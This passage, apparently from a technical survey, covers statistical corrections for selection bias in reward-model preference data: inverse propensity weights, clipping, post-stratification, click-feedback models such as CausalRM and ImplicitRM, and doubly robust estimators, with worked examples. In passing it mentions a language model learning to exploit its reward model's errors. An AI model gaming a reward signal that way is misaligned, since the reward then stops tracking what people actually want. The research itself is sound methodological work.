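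The sum has to run over pairs of models. If a source always pairs a strong model with a weak one, multiplying the two responses' average likelihoods would give a positive probability to pairs of two strong responses, which never occur. The formula also assumes that the curators kept whatever the models wrote. The curators of the Magpie datasets selected responses by their ArmoRM scores, so the models' likelihoods alone give the wrong propensity.

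If the target model wrote both responses in 10% of the pairs for a prompt, the mixture $\mu$ is at least a tenth of the numerator, so the response part of the weight cannot exceed 10.

Often the developer doesn't know which models wrote the responses, or cannot compute the likelihoods because the models are closed. Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest fine-tuning a language model on the pool's responses and using its likelihoods in place of the missing ones. This is straightforward for single responses, but the model would also have to predict the second response from the first to capture which writers appear together. The developer could also train a classifier to tell the pool's pairs from pairs that the target model wrote, which gives the ratio without any likelihoods. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses no weights and instead keeps adapting the reward model to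 the current language model's responses during reinforcement learning, which sped up training in its experiments.

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) leaves out the unknown denominator and multiplies the DPO loss by the current model's probability of each response. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this is correct only if the model that wrote the data was equally likely to write any response. Otherwise, WPO gives too much weight to common responses, which already appear more often in the data. In the paper's tests, WPO beat DPO in three of six combinations of model and task.

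Propensities are easiest to get right when the data come from a designed experiment. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses texts about the Hong Kong protests that researchers had assembled from randomly chosen passages. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong. Lin and colleagues trained a language model to write persuasive texts, weighting each rating by the text's probability under that model divided by its probability in the experiment. The model's texts did better in an evaluation by GPT-4 than those of a model trained on predicted ratings. On a dataset of hateful comments, weighting alone had a slightly lower estimated reward than training on predicted ratings (0.230 against 0.244). These data contain ratings of single texts, not comparisons of pairs, and lack the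 unknown mixture of writers that makes pooled data hard to correct.

### Extreme weights and the cost of clipping

Likelihood ratios multiply across tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Suppose the target model gives each token of a 300-token response a probability 2% higher than the original writer did. The ratio for the whole response is $1.02^{300} \approx 380$. If the same is true of the other response, the pair's weight is about 145,000. If every token's probability is 2% lower instead, the pair's weight is about 0.000005.

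Even differences that average out reduce the effective share of the data. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently across the 600 tokens of a pair. The log-weight is then roughly normal with a variance of $600 \times 0.01 = 6$. In a very large sample, the effective share is $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%. Doubling the length of the responses squares that fraction, leaving 0.0006%.

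Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra loss from learning with weights. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and the part that reflects chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight increases tenfold, keeping that part the same size takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Because the bound covers the worst case, it may be too pessimistic for a given dataset.

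The usual remedy is clipping, which lowers every weight above a cap to the cap. The niche questions illustrate its drawback. Of 1,000 comparisons, 900 come from experts, who get a weight of 0.22, and 100 come from lay people, who get a weight of 8.

| Cap on the weights | Experts' share of the weight | Prefer the detailed answer | Reward gap | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 48% | −0.08 | 155 |
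| 4 | 33% | 53% | +0.13 | 219 |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | +0.41 | 360 |
| Unweighted | 90% | 76% | +1.15 | 1,000 |

Even a cap of 4 gives the gap the wrong sign, and it adds only 64 effective comparisons. Clipping effectively changes the target population to one with more experts. The resulting bias doesn't shrink with more data, so clipping makes most sense in small samples. With 100 comparisons in the same proportions, the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and chance, is 12.4 percentage points without a cap and 11.7 with a cap of 4. With all 1,000, it is 3.9 without the cap and 6.3 with it.

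A gentler alternative is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Ackermann and colleagues did this when testing response weights on language models. A language model drifts away from the responses its reward model learned from, so they periodically retrained the reward model during reinforcement learning. They used the original comparisons, weighted towards the language model's current responses. Another reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons, and a single known model had written all the responses.

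Without weights, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% after two rounds of weighted retraining. But the method also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from the latest version of the language model instead of the original. In a separate single run, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the new penalty alone reached 67.5%. Adding weighted retraining raised the win rate to 68.6% after one round and 71.7% after two. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, and the rest is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

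The weights were also nearly uniform because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of $e^{100}$ into 1.11 and $e^{-100}$ into 0.90. Larger powers, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70% and 74% with no clear trend. The comparison lacks a run that retrained the reward model without weights, so some of the remaining gain may come from replacing a reward model whose errors the language model had learned to exploit.

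### Whether large networks ignore the weights

A more basic objection to weighting is that a large neural network may end up making much the same predictions whatever the weights are. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. The same happened when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

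The shape of the loss explains why. For a comparison that the reward model already gets right by a large gap $m$, the weighted loss is approximately

$$\omega\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln\omega)}.$$

A weight of 8 therefore acts as if the gap were smaller by $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. This matters when gaps are around 3, but hardly at all when they are around 30. A network that can fit every label keeps lowering the loss by widening all the gaps, so the weights have less and less effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse this process formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

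Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that importance weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. They replace the loss's exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as $1/m$. A weight of 8 then acts like dividing the gap $m$ by 8, which still matters however large the gap becomes. On image datasets, their loss improved test accuracy over the weighted standard loss by up to 9%. The drawback for reward modelling is that the fitted gap would no longer equal the log-odds of people's choices.

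Preference data are also less prone to the problem when people disagree about the same pair. No reward gap can fit both the 640 people who chose the detailed answer and the 360 who did not, so the loss has a finite minimum whose position depends on the weights. But if each pair has only one label, a large enough network can fit all the labels.

Reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data, which is a form of early stopping. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help at that stage. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together, and its progress was balanced by step 70. In their simplified mathematical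 model, learning to tell rare classes apart takes longer than it does for common ones, by a factor of about the square root of the imbalance, which is 3.2 here. Weighting removes the delay without changing the end point of training. If a small source in a pool behaves like the rare digits, a single unweighted pass may finish before the reward model has learned what is distinctive about that source's raters.

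Penalising large network parameters (L2 regularisation) also keeps the gaps from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton object that, with L2 regularisation, the strength of the correction depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with selection. A nominal weight of 8 might act like 8 under one penalty and like 3 under another.

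A developer can check whether the weights affected training by testing the reward model on held-out comparisons. The weighted average of its predicted probabilities should match the weighted share of the labels. In the running example, the prediction for the detailed answer should be near 48%. If it is closer to 64%, the weights have had little effect on training.

### Mixture proportions as implicit weights

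Developers rarely estimate propensities. More often, they try several mixtures of sources and keep the one with the best validation score, as the Olmo 3 team did with its nine candidate mixes. Choosing a mixture also weights the comparisons implicitly. If a source supplies a share $p_s$ of the available comparisons and makes up a share $\alpha_s$ of the training data, each of its comparisons has a weight of $\alpha_s/p_s$. For example, giving two sources with 900 and 100 comparisons equal shares of the training data results in weights of 0.56 and 5, and an effective sample size of 360.

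These weights equal inverse propensity weights if selection depends only on the source and $\alpha_s$ is the source's share of the target population. Choosing the proportions by validation score may give quite different values, sometimes for good reasons. For example, it can reduce a source's share because its raters are careless, whereas inverse propensity weights do not depend on label quality.

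Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, extend tuning by score from whole sources to individual comparisons. They used 74,508 pairs from Skywork's 2024 pool and a 9-billion-parameter reward model. For each pair, they estimated how increasing its weight would change the model's loss on three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. In the easy part, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In the hard part, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the normal part the styles match. They then solved for weights that would make the model worse on the easy part and better on the hard part, and retrained it with those weights.

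Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part, so weights can change a large reward model. These weights reduce precision only slightly, since the effective sample size is about three quarters of the actual one. However, they do not estimate the chance of inclusion. About 5% were negative, which is impossible for an inverse probability, and Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

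The weights also had the side effect of lowering accuracy by 44 percentage points on the easy versions of RM-Bench requests that may look unsafe but are harmless and should be answered. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The model had learned from these pairs not to refuse needlessly, but the preferred response in them was also longer, so the correction for length reduced their influence.

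Tuning by score has the same problem as held-out pairs, because a mixture that reproduces the pool's preferences scores higher on validation data from the pool. In the running example, fresh labels from the target population would favour the short answer by only 52% to 48%, and it would take about 2,400 of them to distinguish that from an even split with 95% confidence.

A developer who prefers to tune the weights by score can still work out which population the best-scoring mixture represents. If that mixture gives experts 45% of the weight, the reward model has learned the preferences of a population that is 45% expert. In that population, 58% prefer the detailed answer and the reward gap is +0.32.

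## Correcting for who rates and who stays silent

The weights in the previous section worked because the pool recorded who was an expert and the developer knew how many experts were in the target population. In practice, people mostly decide for themselves whether to rate. Some sign up for paid rating work or visit Chatbot Arena, and most users of an ordinary chat service never rate anything. The evidence below on how raters differ comes from single datasets that recorded who the raters were. The tests of methods for handling users who never rate all simulate the missing ratings.

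### Matching raters to a population

Survey statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by post-stratification. They average the groups' answers, weighting each group by its true size, which usually comes from a census. Back-door adjustment is the same calculation. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots, with topics as the groups and the log of all conversations as the census.

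Post-stratification runs out of data when there are many groups. Five age bands, two genders, four levels of education and eight regions make 320 combinations, or cells. A dataset with 1,500 raters has fewer than five per cell on average, and some cells will be empty. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), which political scientists use to estimate opinion in each US state from national polls, handles this in three steps:

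1. Fit a regression that predicts a person's answer from age, education and so on, and treat the effects of the different age bands (or regions) as draws from a common distribution.
2. Predict the answer for every cell, including the empty ones.
3. Average the predictions in proportion to the cells' sizes in the population.

The common distribution pulls estimates for small groups towards the average. In the version that Morandi and Viswanathan use, a group with $y$ positive answers out of $m$ gets the estimate

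$$\frac{\alpha + y}{\alpha + \beta + m},$$

where the model learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from all the groups together. If $\alpha = 12$ and $\beta = 8$, a group with 2 positive answers out of 2 gets an estimate of 64% instead of 100%. A group with 160 out of 200 gets 78%, close to its raw 80%.

Comparisons of text need one change. A poll offers everyone the same options, but "the first response" is a different text in every comparison, so a group can't have a general taste for it. The group's taste has to attach to features of the response, for example

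$$r_c(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + u_c \cdot f(x,y),$$

where $f$ measures features such as length or formality and $u_c$ is how much more (or less) than average people in cell $c$ like them.

Both methods assume that raters in a cell make the same choices as non-raters in that cell would. This is questionable for people who volunteer to read chatbot answers for an hour, because they may well have more patience for long answers than non-raters of the same age and education.

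### How much demographics explain

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which surveyed its raters, offers some evidence on how much their backgrounds matter. It sorted people's opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion affected the choice of topic. Of the estimated effects, 11% were significant at the 1% level, far more than chance would produce. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel. But 84% of small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. People also disagreed when they had used the same prompt, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked.

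The ranking of the 21 models in PRISM changed with the raters. One model fell four places when only US participants were counted, and another rose seven places among participants from Africa. Some of this is noise, since random samples of 100 people also changed the order of the top ten. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the first choice of at most 45% of the people who saw it next to other models, so a single ranking doesn't match many people's preferences, however the developer weights the raters.

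In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original 1,500 raters after two years to talk to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. The first was the unmodified model. The second was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled choices, and the third with a form of DPO that also learned a set of numbers for each rater from that person's choices. The fourth was given a description of the rater in its prompt. Raters preferred both trained versions to the other two, but the version trained with per-rater numbers was only marginally ahead of the pooled one. In the fourth version, adding a summary of the rater's stated preferences and past choices to a demographic description made little difference.

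If a person's own past ratings add so little, age and education would probably add even less. But the personalized version had little data to learn from, because the median PRISM rater made only 19 comparisons. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can also pick up some group preferences from the kinds of prompts each group writes.

Research on other kinds of labelling also gives mixed results. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a paper on predicting how individuals perceive subjective texts, found no relevant association between people's backgrounds and their labels. It notes that some studies predicted labels better with demographics than from the text alone, but those studies didn't compare this with giving the model each person's ID. That comparison would show whether demographics add anything, because an ID lets a model learn a person's habits directly.

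*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In every country, substantial numbers of people favoured each combination of values. Weighting raters by country would therefore leave most of the disagreement within countries.

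The same study gives a reason to think demographics matter more than existing datasets suggest. When 21 language models answered the survey's prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security. If religious and secular users both see four secular answers to a question about grief, their choices may look much the same, and reweighting the raters can't recover a preference for an answer they were never shown.

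Asking one model for four responses that "represent diverse values" is a partial remedy. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the share of response sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can measure how much people in one demographic group disagree about the same responses.

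### Why demographic weights can remove so little

Suppose the developer in the running example knows who has a degree but not who is an expert. In the target population, 40% of people have a degree. Experts make up 30% of people with a degree and about 13% of those without, which gives the usual 20% overall. Whether someone has a degree explains about 4% of the variation in how likely people are to prefer the detailed answer. Experts are more likely than lay people to enter the pool, whether or not they have a degree.

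| | Share of target population | Share of pool | Experts among them in the pool | Prefer the detailed answer in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 40% | 50% | 72% | 68.8% |
| No degree | 60% | 50% | 48% | 59.2% |

Post-stratification gives $0.4 \times 0.688 + 0.6 \times 0.592 = 63.0\%$. The raw figure was 64% and the correct one is 48%, so the weights removed 1 of the 16 percentage points of error. That reduction equals the degree holders' excess share of the pool times the difference between the two groups' percentages, $0.10 \times 0.096$. Although the weighted pool matches the population's education exactly, most of the error remains because experts are over-represented among raters both with and without degrees.

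*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) points out that the groups could also be defined by non-demographic traits such as ideology, profession or lived experience, if people's views differ systematically along those lines. Here, grouping by profession would remove the whole error. Finding the population shares is difficult, because a census records people's degrees but not their political temperament or patience with long answers. A developer could survey its own users, but those who respond may differ from those who don't.

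### Clicks from the pleased and the annoyed

Users of a chat service can be more or less likely to give feedback depending on what they thought of the response. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance that a rating is missing depends on the rating itself. Recommender systems have the same problem, since people choose which films to rate, and researchers often correct for it with inverse propensity weights.

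For a chatbot, let $q$ be the share of satisfied users, $r_+$ the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and $r_-$ the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. From $N$ responses the service can expect

$$N q\, r_+ \ \text{thumbs-up} \qquad \text{and} \qquad N(1-q)\, r_- \ \text{thumbs-down}.$$

These are two equations with three unknowns. Suppose 10,000 responses receive 160 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, so 44% of the clicks are positive. Each row of this table fits those counts exactly.

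| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 4% |
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% |

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this situation with responses from UltraFeedback, counting a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it 7 or higher out of 10. The true share of satisfactory responses was 62.5%. They gave each topic its own click rate and made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The raw share of positive clicks was 26%. Weighting by each topic's click rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because it gave satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic the same weight. When the researchers made both groups equally likely to click within each topic, the same weighting came within 0.2 percentage points of the true share.

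One way to solve the equations is to find two sets of responses for which the click rates are the same but satisfaction differs. Suppose the service randomly gives some users another version of the chatbot, and 10,000 of its responses get 120 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down. In each version, the satisfied and dissatisfied users must add up to 10,000:

$$\frac{160}{r_+} + \frac{200}{r_-} = 10{,}000, \qquad \frac{120}{r_+} + \frac{400}{r_-} = 10{,}000.$$

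The only solution is $r_+ = 2\%$ and $r_- = 10\%$, so the first version satisfies 80% of its users and the second 60%. This works only if changing the version affects clicking solely through satisfaction. One of Morandi and Viswanathan's models relied on a similar assumption across topics, which was false in their simulation, and its estimate was too high, at 85%.

Their preferred model instead uses rough knowledge of how people click, assuming that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with a wide margin around both figures. It estimated the share at 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions with new random click rates, the interval always contained the true share but was typically 40 percentage points wide.

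The good coverage depends partly on the assumed base click rate of 7%, which was exactly the average of the simulated rates, which ranged from 2% to 12%. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, the assumptions increased the error to 12.5 points, from 2.5 for the raw share.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a real service should set the two assumed figures from its own dashboard. It would double the thumbs-up rate to get $r_+$ and divide thumbs-down by thumbs-up to get $r_-/r_+$. The shortcut assumes that about half of users are satisfied, and they argue that wide margins make up for this guess. But putting those values back into the equations always gives $q = 50\%$, whatever the counts are. In the example, where 80% of users are satisfied, the model would start from 50%, and the total click counts could not correct it.

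### CausalRM

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies propensity weighting to reward models trained on voluntary feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes, which costs much less than paid ratings. People give more feedback on responses they feel strongly about, and some of the feedback is mistaken. To correct for the uneven feedback, CausalRM weights each piece by the inverse of the estimated chance that a user would give feedback on that response. It also replaces the usual loss with one that allows for mistaken feedback.

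A standard way to build a loss of the second kind starts from two error rates. Let $\rho_1$ be the chance that a satisfied user's click appears as negative, and $\rho_0$ the chance that a dissatisfied user's click appears as positive. If $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the ordinary losses for a positive and a negative label, the corrected loss for a positive label is

$$\tilde{\ell}_+ = \frac{(1-\rho_0)\,\ell_+ - \rho_1\,\ell_-}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1},$$

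and the one for a negative label swaps the roles of the two. Averaged over the errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on error-free labels. For example, if 80% of the users who click are satisfied, $\rho_1 = 0.2$ and $\rho_0 = 0.1$, then 66% of the recorded clicks are positive. The correction turns this back into $(0.66 - 0.1)/0.7 = 80\%$. If the developer wrongly sets both rates to 0.1, it gives 70%.

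Error rates may also vary between responses. *CleanRM* (2026) estimates them for each response, using a few error-free labels for calibration, and acknowledges that even a few can be expensive. Its method scores single responses and does not yet cover comparisons.

Weighting each click by the inverse of the chance of feedback on a given text works if the text determines whether users are satisfied, but fails if people disagree about the same response. Suppose all 10,000 users in the first row of the table had seen the same answer. The chance of feedback on it would be 3.6%, so every click would get the same weight of about 28. The weighted share of positive clicks would still be 44%, when the correct share is 80%.

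CausalRM's average absolute errors were 0.27 on HelpSteer, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These datasets contain deliberate ratings, so the tests had to simulate who would have given feedback. Language models trained with its rewards also did better on safety tests, with reported gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench.

### ImplicitRM and its four groups

Copying is harder to interpret than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because users may leave a response uncopied for reasons other than its quality. Suppose a code answer satisfies 60% of users and half of the satisfied ones copy it, while an explanation satisfies 80% but only a tenth of those copy it. The copy rates are 30% and 8%, so a reward model trained with every uncopied response labeled as bad would score the code much higher.

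*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM for this kind of record. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user is satisfied and $T$ be 1 if the user is willing to act on it. A copy appears only when both are 1, so the record is $Y = Y^* T$. Three of the four combinations of $Y^*$ and $T$ give $Y = 0$, so they look the same in the data.

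| Group | Satisfied | Willing to act | Copy recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates the probability $a$ that a response satisfies the user, and the other estimates the probability $b$ that the user is willing to act. An uncopied response then belongs to the three remaining groups with probabilities

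$$\frac{(1-a)\,b}{1-ab}, \qquad \frac{a\,(1-b)}{1-ab}, \qquad \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{1-ab},$$

in the order of the table. If $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, these are 29%, 43% and 29%. The response therefore counts as 43% satisfactory and 57% unsatisfactory, while the naive method would count it as wholly unsatisfactory.

Let $w$ be the total probability of the two positive groups, which is 1 for a copied response. The loss for the satisfaction network is

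$$-\,w \log a - (1-w)\log(1-a).$$

The other network uses the same loss function, with $b$ in place of $a$ and the two active groups in place of the two positive ones. Training alternates between computing the group probabilities and updating both networks while holding those probabilities fixed.

The next table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in the true labels that each method's predictions explain. The true labels are the datasets' own ratings for helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm, split at the median. The doubly robust methods combine propensity weights with a prediction model. NNPU, LaGAM and SelectMix come from research on data with known positives but no known negatives, or on data with wrong labels.

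| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| NNPU | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| LaGAM | 0.232 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
| SelectMix | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM has the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, though SelectMix has a lower average absolute error on the first two. ImplicitRM's $R^2$ is between 0.03 and 0.05 higher than that of the best alternative, but the researchers report only one value per method, with no measure of variation between runs. When they used ImplicitRM's rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an AI judge called 93% of its HarmBench responses safe, compared with 84% for the naive rewards.

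Propensity weighting looks worse here than it would with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because Wang, Yang and colleagues had to treat uncopied responses as negative labels to use it. Many of those labels were wrong, and weighting does not correct them.

The UltraFeedback scores probably overstate the performance of every method in the table, because the methods were built on a frozen language model, the reward model FsfairX, whose training data included UltraFeedback's labels.

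### What the simulation left out

ImplicitRM's main selling point, which separates it from its closest competitors, is that it allows users' willingness to give feedback to vary between responses, as with code and open conversation. The test with simulated users covers missing positive feedback but not this variation. Wang, Yang and colleagues made satisfied users act with probability 1 and dissatisfied users with probability 0.5, then used random masking to set the overall share of satisfied users whose feedback appears. Neither step depends on the topic, so every satisfactory response in a dataset is equally likely to have a copy action recorded.

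An ablation seems to contradict this. Freezing the willingness network lowered $R^2$ from 0.311 to 0.219 on HelpSteer and from 0.787 to 0.646 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the researchers concluded that willingness varies between responses. But a network frozen at the wrong value would lower $R^2$ even if everyone were equally willing.

The simulation also departs from the theory by making users' willingness depend on their satisfaction, whereas the proof assumes that the two are independent for a given text. This is harmless for copies because dissatisfied users never copy anything. Only satisfied users' willingness affects the record, and $b$ can stand for that.

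### Telling preference from willingness

A more serious problem is that the data determine only the product $ab$. If users copy a response 30% of the time, it may be that 60% are satisfied and half of those are willing to copy, or that 90% are satisfied and a third of those are willing, or that 30% are satisfied and all of them are willing. Data from more users would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not separate the two factors. By the paper's theorem, the loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but computing them requires the correct $a$ and $b$.

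The training procedure doesn't separate them either. With unlimited data, it leaves any pair of values whose product is 0.3 unchanged, because the group probabilities computed from $a$ and $b$ yield the same $a$ and $b$ again. Swapping $a$ and $b$ also swaps the two losses and leaves the predicted copy rate unchanged. Since the two networks have the same architecture and input, nothing in the objective determines which of them should learn satisfaction.

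If both networks start with the same predictions and learn at the same speed, they stay equal, and each ends at $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 55\%$. Real networks start from different random weights and share what they learn across texts, so they may end elsewhere. Still, the square root suggests how ImplicitRM could beat the naive method without solving the problem. Suppose half of satisfied users copy the response. A response everyone likes then has a copy rate of 50%, which is the naive estimate of its quality. The square root gives 71%, closer to the correct 100%, and a response nobody likes gets 0 under both estimates.

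Two extra assumptions can separate users' satisfaction from their willingness to copy. If all satisfied users are equally willing to copy, whatever the response, and at least one kind of response satisfies everyone, then the highest copy rate equals the willingness. Dividing each of the other copy rates by it gives the satisfaction rate for that kind of response. The first assumption holds in the simulation but would be false for a service that handles both code and conversation.

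If satisfied users are equally likely to copy either of two responses, copy rates rank the responses correctly even when that likelihood is unknown. For example, if two answers to the same coding question have copy rates of 16% and 12%, the shares of users they satisfy are in a ratio of 4 to 3, but those shares could be 80% and 60% or 40% and 30%. The two possibilities imply different log-odds, so copy rates don't determine the size of the reward gap. The ranking can also be wrong if one answer is a block of code and the other is a paragraph of advice, because people have more reason to copy the code.

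A service can also measure willingness directly by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied. If nearly all of them answer, their answers give $a$, and dividing the copy rate by $a$ gives $b$.

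## Combining weights with a model of preferences

A doubly robust estimator combines back-door adjustment, which needs a correct model of what each group prefers, with weighting, which needs correct propensities. It is consistent if either the model or the propensities are correct. Statisticians have used such estimators for missing data and causal effects since the 1990s. Researchers have adapted them to language models but tested them only on simulated labels, randomly assigned texts and single datasets, so the evidence below does not come from merged pools.

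### Correcting a model with its own errors

An outcome model predicts the preference label from the prompt, the responses and, where known, the rater. Suppose the developer's outcome model in the running example predicts that 70% of experts and 50% of lay people prefer the detailed answer, when the true figures are 80% and 40%. Averaging the predictions in the target proportions gives $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 54\%$ instead of the true 48%.

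The recorded labels reveal the mistake. A residual is a label minus its prediction, and here the residuals average +0.1 among experts and −0.1 among lay people. The original pool has 600 expert comparisons with a correct weight of 1/3 and 400 lay comparisons with a correct weight of 2, so the weighted average of the residuals is

$$\frac{600 \times \frac13 \times 0.1 + 400 \times 2 \times (-0.1)}{1000} = -0.06.$$

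Adding these −6 points to 54% gives the correct 48%. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat p = E_{\text{target}}\big[\hat g(z)\big] + E_{\text{pool}}\big[\omega(z)\,(L - \hat g(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is the prompt, responses and rater type, $\hat g$ is the outcome model, $\omega$ is the weight and $L$ is the label. Only the second term needs labels.

Now suppose the outcome model is right but the developer gives every comparison a weight of 1. The first term is already 48%, and the residuals average zero within each group, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate. The table gives all four combinations.

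| Outcome model | Weights | Outcome model alone | Weights alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Wrong | Right | 54% | 48% | 48% |
| Right | Equal | 48% | 64% | 48% |
| Wrong | Equal | 54% | 64% | 56% |

### When both models are wrong

In the last row, the combined estimate is worse than the outcome model's own 54%. To see why, let $p_c$ be group $c$'s share of the pool, $\omega_c$ its correct weight, $\hat\omega_c$ the weight the developer used, $m_c$ the group's true preference share and $\hat g_c$ the predicted one. The error of the combined estimate is

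$$\sum_c p_c\,(\hat\omega_c - \omega_c)(m_c - \hat g_c) = 0.6 \times \tfrac23 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times (-1) \times (-0.1) = 0.08.$$

Each term is the error in a weight times the error in the outcome model, so it is zero if either error is zero. The total cannot exceed the typical (root-mean-square) error of the weights times that of the outcome model, which is 8.2 points here.

Because the two models' errors multiply, the method is attractive when both models are fairly good. If the developer halves both sets of errors, giving predictions of 75% and 45% and weights of 2/3 and 1.5, the combined error drops from 8 points to 2. The outcome model alone would be off by 3 points and the weights alone by 8.

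But the correction can also make the estimate worse. With equal weights, experts have 60% of the total weight, so their positive residuals outweigh the negative ones and raise an estimate that was already too high. With these predictions, the correction helps only if the weights reduce the experts' share to less than half.

Small propensities amplify the error when both models are wrong. On the 1,000 niche medical questions, lay people made 100 of the comparisons and should get a weight of 8. Suppose the outcome model is right about experts but 5 points too high for lay people, so its own estimate is 52%. Suppose the developer also underestimates the lay share of the pool as 4% instead of 10%, which raises the weight to $0.8/0.04 = 20$. The correction is then $0.1 \times 20 \times (-0.05)$, or −10 points, and the combined estimate is 42%. The outcome model's estimate was 4 points too high,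 and the combined estimate is 6 points too low, even though both errors were only about five percentage points.

Dividing by the sum of the weights would limit the error, because the correction could never exceed the largest residual. It would give 47% here, but it doesn't help in the table's last row, where the weights already average 1.

The two models are also likely to fail together. If nobody recorded who was an expert, the outcome model predicts that 64% of all people prefer the detailed answer, and the developer has no reason to use unequal weights. The residuals average zero, which looks reassuring, but the combined estimate is still 64%. A similar problem may explain why the plain doubly robust baseline in the ImplicitRM tests did worse than the naive method on two of the three simulated datasets.

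### Fitting and correcting on different comparisons

Residuals reveal an outcome model's mistakes only on labels it has not already learned. A large network can memorise its training data. If one person compared two responses and chose the first, the network may predict that choice with 99% confidence, leaving a residual of 0.01. With residuals this small, the correction almost disappears, even though the network's predictions for other texts may still be poor.

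Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, discuss this problem for image generators. In their setting, people label a small random share $p$ of the image pairs, and a cheaper AI model supplies a predicted preference $\hat g$ for every pair. They train on $\hat g$ where there is no human label. Where there is one, they train on the corrected target

$$\hat g + \frac{L - \hat g}{p}.$$

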